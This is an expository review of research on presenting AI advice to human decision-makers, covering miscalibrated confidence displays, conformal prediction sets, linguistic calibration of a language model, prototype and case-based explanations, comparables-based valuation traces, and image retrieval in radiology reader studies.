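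Exaggerating the model's evidence could work by cancelling out a known bias. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment gave the model's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight, so in theory a display that multiplied the strength of that evidence by four would correct for this. But the radiologists also ignored the overlap between the model's evidence and their own. In the cases where this moved their judgment in the wrong direction, exaggerating the evidence would move it further.

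The results also depend on how accurate the advice is. It was right on 90% of the paintings, 26 points better than participants did alone, and on 87.5% of the cities, 17 points better. The gap was only 5 points for sarcasm and 8 for income, and the distortion helped less on those tasks. The paintings and cities therefore resemble the fake hotel reviews, where almost anything that got people to follow the model would have helped. In the researchers' simulations, the benefit fell from 3.1 points to 0.7 as the advice's accuracy fell from 85% to 75%.

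A later pair of experiments found that miscalibrated confidence did harm. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), participants decided whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. The simulated model was always right 70% of the time, but its average displayed confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. After ten practice photographs, participants judged another 30 without feedback. Each experiment had 126 participants. In the second, the researchers told them whether the model was overconfident, underconfident or calibrated, and gave them feedback during practice. The table gives the gain in accuracy between first and final answers, in percentage points:

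| Average confidence shown | Experiment 1: no warning | Experiment 2: warning and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| 70% (calibrated) | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| 80% (too high) | 7.2 | 8.0 |

Without a warning, only about a quarter of the participants with a miscalibrated model noticed the problem. Those with the overconfident model adopted more of its wrong advice, and those with the underconfident model rejected more of its correct advice.

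The warning helped about three quarters of them recognise the miscalibration, but their final answers improved no more than before. People who learned that the model was overconfident also came to doubt its answers, although these were as accurate as in the other groups. They followed wrong advice less often but also rejected correct advice more often, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

Differences between the studies help reconcile their results. People who judged these photographs without the model were right 65% of the time, only about 5 points less than the model. Getting participants to follow it every time would therefore have gained little, and they needed its confidence to judge when to follow it. Vodrahalli and colleagues also fitted their distortion to data on how people respond, whereas Li and colleagues shifted the average by ten points.

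Exaggeration has another drawback, even when it raises average accuracy. Suppose a physician orders biopsies above a risk of 70%. If the true risk is 60% and the screen shows 80%, she will order a biopsy she would have rejected had she known the true risk. The more carefully she reads the number, the more the exaggeration harms her decisions, because it corrects for a mistake she doesn't make. If physicians learn that the hospital inflates its scores, even those who once benefited may start to discount them.

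Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their method can mislead users and say it isn't suitable for practical use. Li and colleagues raise the case where whoever controls the display has their own interests. Someone could just as easily set such a method to find the number most likely to sell a treatment as the number most likely to produce the right decision, and the person reading the screen cannot see which objective was chosen.

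### Matching the person's own confidence

Using one distortion for everybody ignores what a doctor thinks about her patient. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) makes the adjustment depend on how confident she already is. The paper first proves that a sensible person may be unable to make the best decisions with a perfectly calibrated model. "Sensible" here means that if she would act at some level of confidence, she would also act if her confidence or the model's were higher.

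The clotting test illustrates the problem. Suppose the model sees only the test result, and the doctor knows only whether the patient takes warfarin. She worries more about patients who do. Patients fall into four groups of equal size, and the table gives the share in each group who have something wrong:

| | Normal clotting (model: 40%) | Slow clotting (model: 60%) |
|---|---|---|
| No blood thinner (doctor: 40%) | 0% | 80% |
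| Warfarin (doctor: 60%) | 80% | 40% |

Both the doctor and the model are calibrated. If the doctor should act whenever the risk is above 50%, the best policy is to act only in the two groups with an 80% risk, which is the right decision for 80% of all patients. But for patients on warfarin, this means acting when the model predicts a 40% risk and not acting when it predicts 60%. A doctor who sees only her own percentage and the model's is unlikely to arrive at that rule. If a rise in either percentage never makes her less willing to act, the best she can do is act in every group except the one with a 0% risk, which is right for 75% of patients.

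Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a model's confidence aligned with a person's if the true risk never falls when both confidences rise or stay the same. They prove that under alignment there is always a sensible policy that is also the best possible one. Small violations of alignment cause a loss at most proportional to their size.

One way to achieve alignment is to ask the doctor for her confidence before she sees the model's, and calibrate the model separately for each level of her confidence. Calibration within many groups at once is called multicalibration. Computer scientists first developed it to make predictions fair to different groups of people. In the example, the display would change to 0% and 80% for patients without a blood thinner, and to 80% and 40% for those on warfarin. The doctor could then act whenever the number was above 50%, and be right for 80% of patients.

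However, the adjusted number already includes her opinion, so she would count that opinion twice if she combined the number with her own estimate. A designer would have to tell her that the number replaces her estimate, and she would have to believe it. The method also needs many past cases with independent judgements at every level of confidence. If doctors mean different things by "fairly sure", or change how they report confidence once they know it affects the display, the adjustment will be wrong.

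The evidence that alignment helps is suggestive. The 2023 paper reanalysed data from the painting, cities, sarcasm and income tasks. People given advice outperformed the advice alone only on the cities task, which also had the best alignment. But the four tasks differ in many other ways, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez ask readers to treat the comparison with caution.

*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) reports a follow-up experiment with 703 participants. In each of 24 rounds, a participant saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black ones and guessed the colour of a card the computer drew from the pile. She then saw a model's calibrated confidence that the card was red, and could change her guess. To vary the alignment, the researchers changed which cards participants saw. After a poor first guess, participants in the better-aligned groups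 were at least 15 percentage points more likely to switch to the best one.

That is a large difference, but these groups also saw different samples of cards, so it may not be due to alignment alone. A fairer comparison is between two groups that saw the same kinds of cards, one of which was shown confidence values that the researchers had recalibrated to the participants' own confidence. The recalibration cut the largest alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12, and participants made the best guess about 2 percentage points more often. The evidence for this improvement was strong in rounds where the first guess was already the best one, and weak in the others. The researchers suggest that a smaller alignment error might have produced a larger effect.

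Alignment may also make it easier to learn from experience. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, compare how much a learner loses, with and without alignment, while she finds out which combinations of her confidence and the model's call for action. Suppose she has 4 levels of confidence and the model can show 100 different values. Without alignment, she may have to learn the right decision separately for each of the 400 combinations. With perfect alignment, she needs to learn only 4 cut-offs, one for each level of her confidence, because at each level the right decision changes only once as the model's confidence rises.

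Without alignment, the total loss over T decisions grows, in the worst case, at least in proportion to √(400 × T). With alignment, the researchers' algorithm has a loss that grows no faster than √(4 × T × log T), a bound that doesn't depend on the number of values the model can show. They ran the algorithm on data from two earlier experiments and found that a learner that assumed perfect alignment could still do better than one that didn't, provided that a weaker form of alignment held. The learner in these results is an algorithm that receives the true answer after every case, but a physician who decides against a biopsy often never learns whether the patient had cancer.

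### Showing a set of possible answers

When there are more than two possible answers, a model can show all the plausible ones instead of a single answer with a confidence. Conformal prediction is a way to build such sets so that they contain the true answer at a chosen rate. The usual version has four steps:

1. Collect past cases with known answers that the model did not see in training.
2. Give each case a score equal to 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true answer. A high score means that the true answer surprised the model.
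3. Choose an acceptable error rate α. With n cases, sort the scores from lowest to highest and find the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This is the threshold.
4. For a new case, include every answer whose score would be at or below the threshold.

Suppose a doctor diagnoses skin conditions from photographs that patients send in. The developer has nine past patients, with scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90, and accepts an error rate of 20%. The position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth score, 0.70. The set therefore includes every diagnosis with a model probability of at least 30%. If the model gives a new patient 50% for eczema, 35% for psoriasis and 15% for melanoma, the doctor sees "eczema or psoriasis". If it gives another patient 90% for eczema, she sees only "eczema".

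The guarantee follows from the ranks of the scores. If the new patient comes from the same population as the other nine, her score is equally likely to take any place among the ten. It therefore has at least an 80% chance of being one of the eight lowest. If it is, it is no higher than the threshold, so the set includes the true diagnosis. The guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate or its probabilities are not calibrated, though a poor model will produce large sets.

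*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the 80% guarantee is an average over all patients and over all the calibration samples that the developer might have drawn. The sets could contain the true diagnosis for 95% of patients with light skin and 60% of patients with dark skin. The doctor therefore can't read the 80% as the chance that the set in front of her contains the true diagnosis, although some published papers make this mistake. No method can guarantee 80% for every individual patient without further assumptions about the data. The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to patients who share whatever the doctor noticed during a conversation.

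A set also leaves out the probabilities that the developer used to build it. The doctor in the example might want to refer any patient with a 15% risk of melanoma to a specialist, but melanoma isn't in the set. Since anyone with the full list of probabilities and the threshold can work out the set, the set can never be more useful than the list to an ideal decision-maker. Showing the set makes sense only if real people handle a short list of names better than a long list of percentages.

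*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered trial with 450 participants and three tasks. Participants named objects that flashed on the screen for 0.22 seconds, identified the emotion in online comments, or classified names in sentences from Wikipedia. Some worked alone, some saw the model's three most likely answers each time, and some saw a conformal set, which had between 1.7 and 2.5 answers on average. The researchers matched the two kinds of set so that they contained the true answer about equally often.

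On every task, participants were more accurate with conformal sets than with three answers (p between 0.0008 and 0.02) or on their own. On the emotion task, they were right 59.1% of the time with conformal sets and 55.4% with three answers. In an unplanned analysis, the benefit was largest when the set had only one answer, so much of it may have come from simply telling people the model's answer when the model was confident.

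The model alone was still more accurate than people with conformal sets on two of the three tasks. On the emotion task, its top answer was right 67.2% of the time. No group saw the model's top answer with a probability, so the trial can't show whether replacing that display with a set would be better. It does show that a set whose size varies with the model's uncertainty is more useful than one of fixed size.

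Another approach is to make people choose from the set. According to Cresswell and colleagues, Straitouri and colleagues proposed this in 2023, together with a search for the error rate that would make the expert most accurate. The search has to balance two effects, because a smaller set gives the expert fewer wrong answers to choose from but is more likely to exclude the true answer, which makes a mistake certain. Their tests used simulated experts. A follow-up by Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez used human participants and found that people who had to choose from the set did better than people who were free to ignore it.

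The participants in that follow-up classified images, so they probably had little relevant information that the model lacked. But a doctor who has examined the patient may have good reason to consider a diagnosis outside the set. In interviews that Hullman and colleagues cite, clinicians described using sets to rule out conditions that would make a treatment risky and to decide which patients should stay in hospital. For both purposes, a missing diagnosis matters more than an extra one, so a single error rate for all diagnoses is a poor fit.

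### Training a language model on its reader's forecasts

A language model usually answers in paragraphs, which may contain many claims of varying reliability and no numbers. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes judging such text by the forecasts people make after reading it. The paper calls a model linguistically calibrated if its text lets readers give calibrated probabilities for the answers to related questions.

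The researchers first taught Llama 2 7B, a small language model that Meta released in 2023, to write paragraphs with statements of confidence, such as an estimated 30% chance that a claim is true. They then rewarded it for useful text. A simulated reader, built from language models, used each paragraph to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a question about the topic. The model received a higher reward when the reader put more probability on the true answer. A confident falsehood therefore lowered the reward more than an admission of doubt did, while vague text received little reward because it left the reader no better informed.

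In tests, both simulated and human readers made better-calibrated forecasts with the model than with versions the researchers had trained for factual accuracy. Their forecasts were about as accurate. The improvement carried over to scientific and biomedical questions unlike the training data.

Of these methods, this one comes closest to training on Lipton's "real-world purpose", because the reward depends on what a reader believes after reading. But it relies on its simulated reader as Bansal and colleagues rely on their rational user. The simulated reader has no examination findings of its own and takes a stated 30% to mean 30%. A doctor who already knows half of the paragraph's content might count that half twice. If developers replaced the simulated reader with one that misjudged probabilities as people do, the reward would favour text that exaggerates.

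## How similar past cases are chosen, and whose idea of similarity counts

A model can give a physician a probability, a set of labels or a paragraph, each of which summarises what the model has extracted from its training cases. Lipton suggested also showing the physician some of those cases. But the system then needs a measure of which earlier patients count as similar, and a representation that predicts cancer well may not match what a physician sees in the images.

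### From a new scan to a few old ones

Such a system works in four steps:

1. Encode. A neural network turns the new scan into a representation, a list of numbers. It has already done this for every scan in the archive.
2. Measure. The system calculates the distance between the new list and each stored one. The usual choice is Euclidean distance: subtract the lists number by number, square the differences, add them up and take the square root.
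3. Select. A rule picks the cases to show, for example the three nearest.
4. Display. The physician sees the chosen scans with their known outcomes.

If each list had only two numbers, a new scan at (3, 4) would be 1 away from a stored scan at (3, 5) and 5 away from one at (6, 8). Real lists are much longer. In *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023) used lists of 50 or 512 numbers, taken from the end of the network, just before the step that produces the label.

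Every step affects what the physician sees. Two networks with the same prediction error can arrange the same archive differently, so one network's nearest case may be far away in the other's arrangement. An archive may also contain few examples of a rare disease. The system always returns a nearest case, even when nothing in the archive is close, and a display without distances doesn't show how close that case is.

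A past case can be useful without matching the current one in every respect. Kim, Rudin and Shah (2015) note in *The Bayesian Case Model* that someone who likes the same horror films as you can help you find good ones, whatever they think of cartoons. A useful measure of similarity must therefore give weight to the features that matter for the decision.

### What a past case can show that a label can't

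A physician can compare an earlier malignant scan with the new one, see that the earlier tumour had a ragged edge while the new shadow has a smooth one, and decide whether that difference matters. If the display includes the earlier patient's history, she can also compare facts that the model never received.

Cases can also show the evidence for rival diagnoses. Suppose the new scan resembles one past case of tuberculosis and one of lung cancer, and the resemblance to the tuberculosis case comes mainly from a scar. If the physician knows that the scar dates from an operation, she can discount that resemblance. If she saw only a probability for each diagnosis, she wouldn't know that the scar had contributed to one of them.

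A third use is to reveal when a prediction is unreliable. If the patient is a child and all the nearest scans come from adults, the physician has reason to doubt the prediction, even if the model assigns it a high probability. She also has reason to doubt it if the neighbours have conflicting diagnoses or look nothing like the new scan. But neighbours can also look dissimilar to her when the prediction is sound, because the network measures similarity by features she doesn't notice. Unless the network's representation roughly matches her own sense of similarity, she can't tell these situations apart.

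### Do the cases drive the prediction?

A stored case drives a prediction if deleting the case could change the prediction. The nearest cases easily meet this test in the oldest method, the k-nearest-neighbour classifier, which finds the k stored cases closest to the new one and predicts their most common label. If three of the five nearest cases are malignant, the classifier predicts "malignant", and deleting one of the three could change the answer.

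In the method Lipton described, the network makes its prediction first and the system looks up neighbours afterwards, so deleting a neighbour from the archive changes the display but not the prediction. The neighbour influenced the network during training, but so did thousands of other cases. It is connected to the prediction because the network encodes its scan and the current one in nearly the same way, and so will usually give them similar probabilities.

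Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, made past cases part of the calculation itself. Their network, ProtoPNet, identifies bird species by comparing parts of a new photograph with prototypes, which are parts of training photographs:

1. An ordinary image network divides the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid and produces a list of numbers for each of the 49 patches.
2. For each prototype, ProtoPNet finds the patch with the smallest squared distance d² and gives it a similarity score of log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)). The small constant ε keeps the score finite when the match is perfect.
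3. Each species' total is a weighted sum of the similarity scores, and the totals determine the predicted probabilities.

If ε is negligible, a squared distance of 0.01 gives a score of about 4.6, and a squared distance of 1 gives about 0.7. In one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head scored 6.5 against a prototype head and the wing scored 4.4 against a prototype wing.

Each of the 200 species has ten prototypes. A prototype starts as a list of numbers that training can adjust. Training then replaces it with the list for the nearest patch in a real photograph of the same species, so the picture on the screen corresponds to the list that the network uses. Two extra terms in the loss push at least one patch of each photograph towards a prototype of its own species and push all its patches away from the prototypes of other species.

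This design lost little accuracy on the bird photographs. In comparisons with six ordinary networks, ProtoPNet was more accurate in two and less accurate in four, by at most 3.5 percentage points.

The review *This looks like what?* (2025) gives the usual reasons for regarding ProtoPNet as interpretable: its last step is a simple linear model, that step depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The first two follow from the design, but whether a prototype is meaningful depends on the viewer. A person may see little resemblance between two patches that ProtoPNet scores as highly similar, or may see a resemblance but be unable to tell whether the score reflects colour or shape. A follow-up, *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020), therefore adds explanations of the prototypes. Chen and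 colleagues also found that some prototypes matched patches of background, though their method can remove these automatically.

Prototypes have a more indirect role in Kim and colleagues' Bayesian Case Model, which sorts cases into clusters without using labels. It represents each cluster by one real case, the prototype, and a short list of defining features. In a collection of recipes, for example, the chilli cluster had "Generic Chili Recipe" as its prototype and beer, chilli powder and tomato as its defining ingredients.

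In the model, cases in a cluster usually match the prototype on the defining features and vary freely on the others. With the settings in one of the paper's examples, a defining feature with three possible values matches the prototype about 96% of the time on average (51 in 53), while any other such feature takes each value a third of the time. A case can also combine features of several prototypes, as a strawberry cheesecake combines features of other desserts.

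Kim and colleagues predict a label by giving a separate classifier the weights that describe how strongly a case belongs to each cluster. The prototypes affect the prediction because they shape the clusters, but the classifier never directly compares a new case with a prototype.

In one experiment, 24 people saw lists of ingredients and had to assign each recipe to a cluster. They were right 85.9% of the time when the ingredients of a prototype, a real recipe, represented each cluster, and 71.3% of the time when the most characteristic ingredients from LDA, a standard clustering method without prototypes, did. Prototypes may have worked better because a real recipe shows which ingredients go together. However, participants were identifying clusters, and nobody measured whether prototypes helped them make a decision. Participants also reported no clear preference for the prototypes, so their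 opinions would have been a poor guide to which display helped them more.

An interactive version lets the user influence the clusters. Kim, Glassman and colleagues (2015) note in *iBCM* that a clustering can score well on its own statistical measure without being useful to the person who needs it, so their system balances the user's input against the patterns in the data. *iBCM* reports that users obtained more satisfactory clusters with interaction than without it, and that programming teachers used the system to group students' assignments for grading. One teacher might reasonably want to group assignments by algorithm and another by type of mistake, so there may be no single correct measure of similarity for a system to learn.

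Prototypes are typical by design, so a physician who sees only prototypes may think a disease is more uniform than it is. Liu and colleagues cite a 2016 paper by Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!*, which proposes showing "criticisms" as well. The method picks a set of prototypes whose distribution is as close as possible to that of the whole archive. It then picks criticisms from the regions where the two distributions still differ most. The selection needs only the data and a measure of similarity, and the criticisms are not used to make predictions. They show the physician that some patients with pneumonia, for example, look unlike the textbook case.

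### Justification and neutral support

A system can use the same archive of past cases for what Liu and colleagues call justification or neutral decision support. In justification, the physician sees the model's prediction and the nearest stored case with the same label. If the model predicts pneumonia, she sees the most similar pneumonia patient. In neutral decision support, she sees the nearest pneumonia patient and the nearest healthy one, without a prediction, and decides which of them the new patient resembles more.

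When the system picks a past case to justify its prediction, the label on that case gives the doctor no new information. Once the model has predicted pneumonia, the system shows a pneumonia case whatever the new scan looks like. If she treats that case's diagnosis as further evidence of pneumonia, she counts the model's prediction twice. Only the degree of resemblance between the two scans can add anything, and she has nothing to compare it with, because she doesn't see how closely the best healthy case would have matched.

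Neutral support gives her that comparison without pushing her towards an answer, but it hides how common each outcome is among similar patients. Suppose that five of one patient's ten nearest cases had cancer, and only one of another patient's did. Neutral support would show one cancer case and one healthy case for both patients. A physician who orders biopsies above a risk of 30% would want to treat the two patients differently, and a list of the ten nearest cases would let her. Liu and colleagues warn that showing one case of each may distort people's impression of the data as a whole. They also note that when a patient is close to the boundary between two diagnoses, both neighbours may look so much like the new scan that the physician can't choose between them.

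Neutral support always shows one case of each kind, so a person with no other information can decide only by judging which looks more like the case at hand. This works well only if she finds the correct neighbour more similar than the other one.

### Why a classifier's neighbours can look wrong

Liu and colleagues train their classifiers with cross-entropy (also called log loss), which rewards a network for separating the labels. It doesn't reward the network for placing two pneumonia scans close together or far apart according to how alike they look. The network can also use patterns that people find counterintuitive or can't see.

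Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with two fictional insects, the weevil and the vespula. A weevil has a mid-sized head and a mid-sized body, and any other combination is a vespula. Tail length and texture also vary but have nothing to do with the species. Suppose that each feature has a value from 0 to 1, and that the archive contains two weevils:

| | Head | Body | Tail | Texture | Distance using head and body | Distance using all four |
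|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New insect | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | | |
| Weevil P | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.06 |
| Weevil Q | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

A classifier that has learned to ignore tails and texture would choose P, even though P's long tail and different texture make it look quite unlike the new insect. A person who notices all four features would choose Q. Both weevils have the right label, so the classifier's error rate would not reveal any problem.

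### Training on what people find similar

To bring the two ideas of similarity together, Liu and colleagues asked crowdworkers which of two candidate images looked more similar to a reference image. Each answer gives a triplet (r, +, −), meaning that the worker judged image + to be closer to the reference r than image −. For photographs of butterflies and moths, 80 workers answered 50 questions each, giving 4,000 triplets. For chest X-rays, which workers found harder to compare, 100 workers answered 20 questions each, giving 2,000.

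The researchers then trained a single network on a combined loss:

λ × cross-entropy + (1 − λ) × triplet loss

The triplet loss adds up max(d(r, +) − d(r, −) + 1, 0) over the triplets, where d is the distance between two representations. If the two distances are 2 and 3.5, the loss is zero, because the preferred image is closer by more than 1. Distances of 2 and 2.5 give a loss of 0.5, and distances of 3 and 2 give a loss of 2. Training pulls together images that people find alike and pushes others away. With λ at 1 the network is an ordinary classifier, and with λ at 0 it learns only similarity. The main experiments set λ to 0.5.

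Workers sometimes judged the image with the wrong label to be the more similar one. The researchers could filter out these triplets before training, which removed about 16% of the butterfly triplets and 21% of the X-ray triplets. A triplet can conflict with the labels only if its two candidates have different labels. If the researchers drew the candidates at random, that was true of about half the triplets, so the workers' choices conflicted with the diagnosis in roughly 40% of the X-ray comparisons where a conflict was possible, compared with the 50% expected from pure guessing.

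They first tested the method on 2,000 images of the fictional insects, with a simulated person in place of the crowdworkers. This person compares insects by a weighted distance over the four features. By changing the weights, the researchers controlled the simulated person's "alignment" with the task, meaning how often the stored insect that looks most similar to her has the right label. The table gives her accuracy with neutral support, where she always picks the label of the insect that looks more similar:

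| Alignment | Classifier only | Similarity only | Combined, all triplets | Combined, filtered triplets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.3% | 56.8% | 60.3% | 75.9% |
| 80% | 89.9% | 77.5% | 80.1% | 90.1% |
| 92% | 89.7% | 86.8% | 88.0% | 94.9% |
| 100% | 92.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Liu and colleagues report that the filtered version did best at every level, though its lead over the classifier at 50% and 80% was far smaller than the margin of error. Teaching the network what a person finds similar doesn't help her much if she pays attention to the wrong features. Without filtering, the combined representation did worse than the classifier alone in every row but the last.

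In the simulation, at least, the gain came from the judgements of similarity and not from extra training on the true labels, which filtering uses. At 92% alignment, accuracy fell to 72.3% when the researchers generated triplets from the labels alone, with no human judgement. Accuracy was 96.0% when they used only triplets whose two candidates had the same label, so that the choice between them could not reveal the label.

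### Butterflies, moths and chest X-rays

In the experiments with people, crowdworkers saw an image and one labelled example from each class. They did not see the model's prediction. The examples came from the classifier's representation, from the combined one or from a random draw within each class:

| How the system chose the two examples | Butterflies and moths | Pneumonia on chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
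| At random within each class | 77.5% | 65.9% |
| Nearest by the classifier's representation | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Nearest by the combined representation | 95.3% | 79.1% |

The paper reports gains over two baselines. The abstract's gains of 17.8 points for butterflies and 13.2 for pneumonia are over random examples, while the introduction's gains of 34.8 and 15.3 points are over the classifier's neighbours. All four figures are correct, but combining one from the abstract with one from the introduction would mix baselines.

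The classifier's neighbours were significantly less helpful than random examples on butterflies and moths (p = 0.000003). On the X-rays the difference was only 2.1 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.39). The classifiers were right about 97% of the time, but their neighbours didn't help more than random examples in either task. This is strong evidence that an accurate classifier doesn't automatically provide useful cases.

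In the butterfly task, each class contained just two species, so a random example from the right class would show the right species about half the time. Workers who always recognised a matching species and otherwise guessed would be right 75% of the time, which is close to their actual accuracy with random examples. The combined representation could therefore achieve most of its gain by finding examples of the same species. An ordinary classifier isn't trained to separate the two species of moth, since both have the same label.

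But this explanation doesn't fit all the data. When workers compared the two representations' nearest images from the predicted class, they preferred the combined representation's image only 53% of the time for butterflies and moths. For X-rays the figure was 52%, which was not significantly more than half. If these images looked about equally similar to the test image, most of the gain should have come from the nearest images in the other class. Liu and colleagues didn't ask workers to compare those, but a simulated judge they had trained on the workers' triplets rated the combined representation's images as closer to the test image in 97.5% of cases. That should have made the workers' choice harder.

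The simulated judge had also scored 87.5% with both representations that the researchers then used in the butterfly experiment, where real workers scored 95.3% with one and 60.5% with the other. So the method seems to work, at least for these images, but it isn't clear why it works so well. The butterfly test set had only about 40 images, and a replication with more species would help.

Neither experiment included people who saw no examples, so the results can't show whether the examples helped compared with looking at the image alone. The workers were less accurate than the classifiers, and would have done better if they had seen the predictions and followed them. The experiments therefore test how the two representations choose cases, but provide little evidence about whether to show cases instead of predictions.

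The X-ray participants had no medical training beyond a short introduction and quiz. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such workers may judge by superficial features. A radiologist might ignore the patient's posture and the brightness of the film and compare the borders of a shadow. The researchers expect that triplets from experts would give better representations, and that experts would still make better decisions with cases chosen this way than with a classifier's neighbours. They did not test either expectation. A hospital using the method would probably need its own radiologists to provide the comparisons. Clinical reader studies have tested retrieval with doctors, but they used other ways of choosing cases.

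### When a justification becomes persuasion

Liu and colleagues warn against a simpler design, in which the best available classifier makes the prediction and a separate network that learns only human similarity finds the neighbours. The neighbours would look convincing, but they would come from a representation that played no part in the prediction, so the result, they write, "becomes persuasion rather than justification".

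The objection is strongest when the prediction is wrong. Suppose the classifier predicts pneumonia because of a mark that one hospital's X-ray machine leaves on its images. A separate similarity network would still find a pneumonia patient with similar lungs, so the physician would see a plausible reason for a prediction that was actually based on the mark. If the past case were chosen using the classifier's own representation, she might see lungs that looked different and become suspicious.

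A single representation reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. In the combined network, the search for neighbours uses the same list of numbers as the final step that produces the label, but the label can depend mostly on some of those numbers and the distance mostly on others. The neighbours still fail the deletion test, so the display can't show that the model made its prediction because of them.

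Liu and colleagues measured how far the selection of examples alone can steer people. In their "persuasive" condition, workers saw the nearest example from the predicted class and the furthest example from the other class. With the combined representation, the workers' accuracy rose to 97.8% on butterflies and moths and 90.0% on X-rays. The researchers used this display only to evaluate representations and don't recommend it. It raised accuracy because the predictions were nearly always right. When a prediction is wrong, the same rule pairs the most convincing example of the wrong answer with the least convincing example of the right one.

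The warning applies less clearly to neutral support, where the display includes no prediction for the cases to justify. A past patient with a confirmed diagnosis is real evidence about similar patients, whichever network found her, provided that the rule treats each diagnosis the same way. Liu and colleagues left the similarity-only network out of their human experiments because it can't predict labels. But neutral support needs only the stored cases' known labels, and they used that network for neutral support in the insect simulation. It did worse there than the classifier unless the simulated person's alignment was perfect, so it might not have done well with people either, but testing it with them would have shown how much the classifier contributes.

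### Adjusting for the differences

Even a well-chosen past case differs from the new one, and the person has to estimate how much each difference matters. *Comparables XAI* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) adapts a solution from property valuation. Valuers start from the sale prices of similar houses, called comparables, and adjust each price for how that house differs from the one they are valuing. *Comparables XAI* uses a trained model to work out the adjustments.

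In one example from the paper, a comparable sold for $600,000. The system changes it into the house being valued, one attribute at a time:

| Change to the comparable | Effect on price | Adjusted price |
|---|---|---|
| None (actual sale) | | $600,000 |
| Living area from 1,180 to 910 square feet | −$76,800 | $523,200 |
| Condition from 3 to 4 | +$2,800 | $525,900 |
| Distance to downtown from 2.39 to 2.34 miles | +$44,800 | $570,700 |

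The figures are rounded. A second comparable sold for $710,000, or $662,300 after adjustments. The system averages the two adjusted prices, with more weight on the more similar house, and gets $620,200.

The model's direct prediction for the house was much lower, at $504,600, partly because the adjustments start from real sale prices and the model had underpriced both comparables, by 7.6% and 11.3%. The screen shows these errors, so a user can infer that the model may be underpricing this house as well, which she could not infer from the prediction alone.

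The steps can also expose strange behaviour in the model. In the table, moving the house about 80 metres closer to downtown adds $44,800, which is hard to believe. A buyer who knows the area could question that step and keep the others.

The system finds the steps by fitting a chain of straight segments to the model's predictions along a path from the comparable to the new case. The main term in its loss keeps the chain close to those predictions. Other terms favor few changes at each step, one change per attribute, no reversals of direction and steps of similar size. These other terms make the path easier to follow but can make it less faithful to the model.

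Zhang and colleagues tested this "trace" with 330 online participants, who estimated either house prices or salaries. Each participant saw one of four displays:

- comparables without adjustments
- comparables with a linear regression fitted across them
- comparables with adjustments from a straight-line approximation of the model
- comparables with the step-by-step trace

The number of comparables varied from one to four. For each case, participants gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true value, and the researchers took its midpoint as the estimate. Participants with the trace had smaller errors than those with the other displays (p < 0.0001) and gave narrower ranges (p = 0.0008). The other three displays did not differ significantly from one another, so simple linear adjustments gave no clear benefit. Errors fell when participants had two comparables instead of one, and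 rose again when they had four instead of three (p = 0.0014).

The trace helped people estimate values, but the experiment can't show whether they understood it or just copied its estimate. The screen showed an overall estimate calculated from the comparables, and the trace's estimate was the most accurate in the researchers' tests without people, so participants could have done better just by staying close to it. In an earlier study with 25 students, one participant said he had become convinced after a few practice cases and later felt too lazy to open the detailed steps. Participants in the main study didn't rate the trace as significantly more helpful than the other displays.

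This method suits cases described by a few named attributes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it could also explain a disease risk score, by adjusting a past patient's risk for differences in age or blood pressure. A chest X-ray has no such attributes, and changing one pixel at a time would not be meaningful to a radiologist. The method also doesn't choose the comparables, so someone still has to decide which houses or patients are similar enough to start from.

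The researchers also interviewed five property professionals, who liked changing one attribute at a time because it resembles their own practice. One, who often struggles to find enough comparables, thought the hypothetical houses along the trace could serve as additional references. Another rightly objected that these houses have no real market price, since each hypothetical price is the real sale price plus the model's adjustments. A valuer who treated three steps of one trace as three more comparables would be counting the same sale and the same model several times.

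## Similar cases in diagnosis: what reader studies found

When radiologists don't recognise a disease, they look for similar past cases in textbooks or on websites such as Radiopaedia, an online library of cases. But they have to search with words, and they may not know what to type if they can't name what they see. Content-based image retrieval lets them search with the image itself. Several groups have tested it in reader studies, in which clinicians diagnose a fixed set of cases with and without an aid.

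### Searching with part of a scan

Most of these studies concern interstitial lung diseases, a family of more than 200 disorders that can inflame and scar the lungs. Many are rare, and the same pattern on a CT scan, such as a hazy grey area, can occur in several of them. Haubold, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *AI co-pilot*, tested a system called Similar Patient Search, which a radiologist uses as follows:

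1. She outlines an abnormal region on one slice of the scan.
2. A neural network turns the region into a representation, and the software finds the nearest matches among 13,658 regions that an expert marked in the scans of 621 earlier patients.
3. She sees the eight diseases with the most similar regions, with sample images of each, and can open a textbook entry on any of them.
4. She compares the images with her own scan and revises her differential diagnosis, the list of diseases that could explain what she sees.

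The software's results depend on the region the radiologist outlines. If she marks a harmless scar and overlooks the abnormality next to it, the software will return scans of patients with similar scars. A close match is therefore not an independent second opinion on the whole scan.

### Diagnosis, resemblance and decisions

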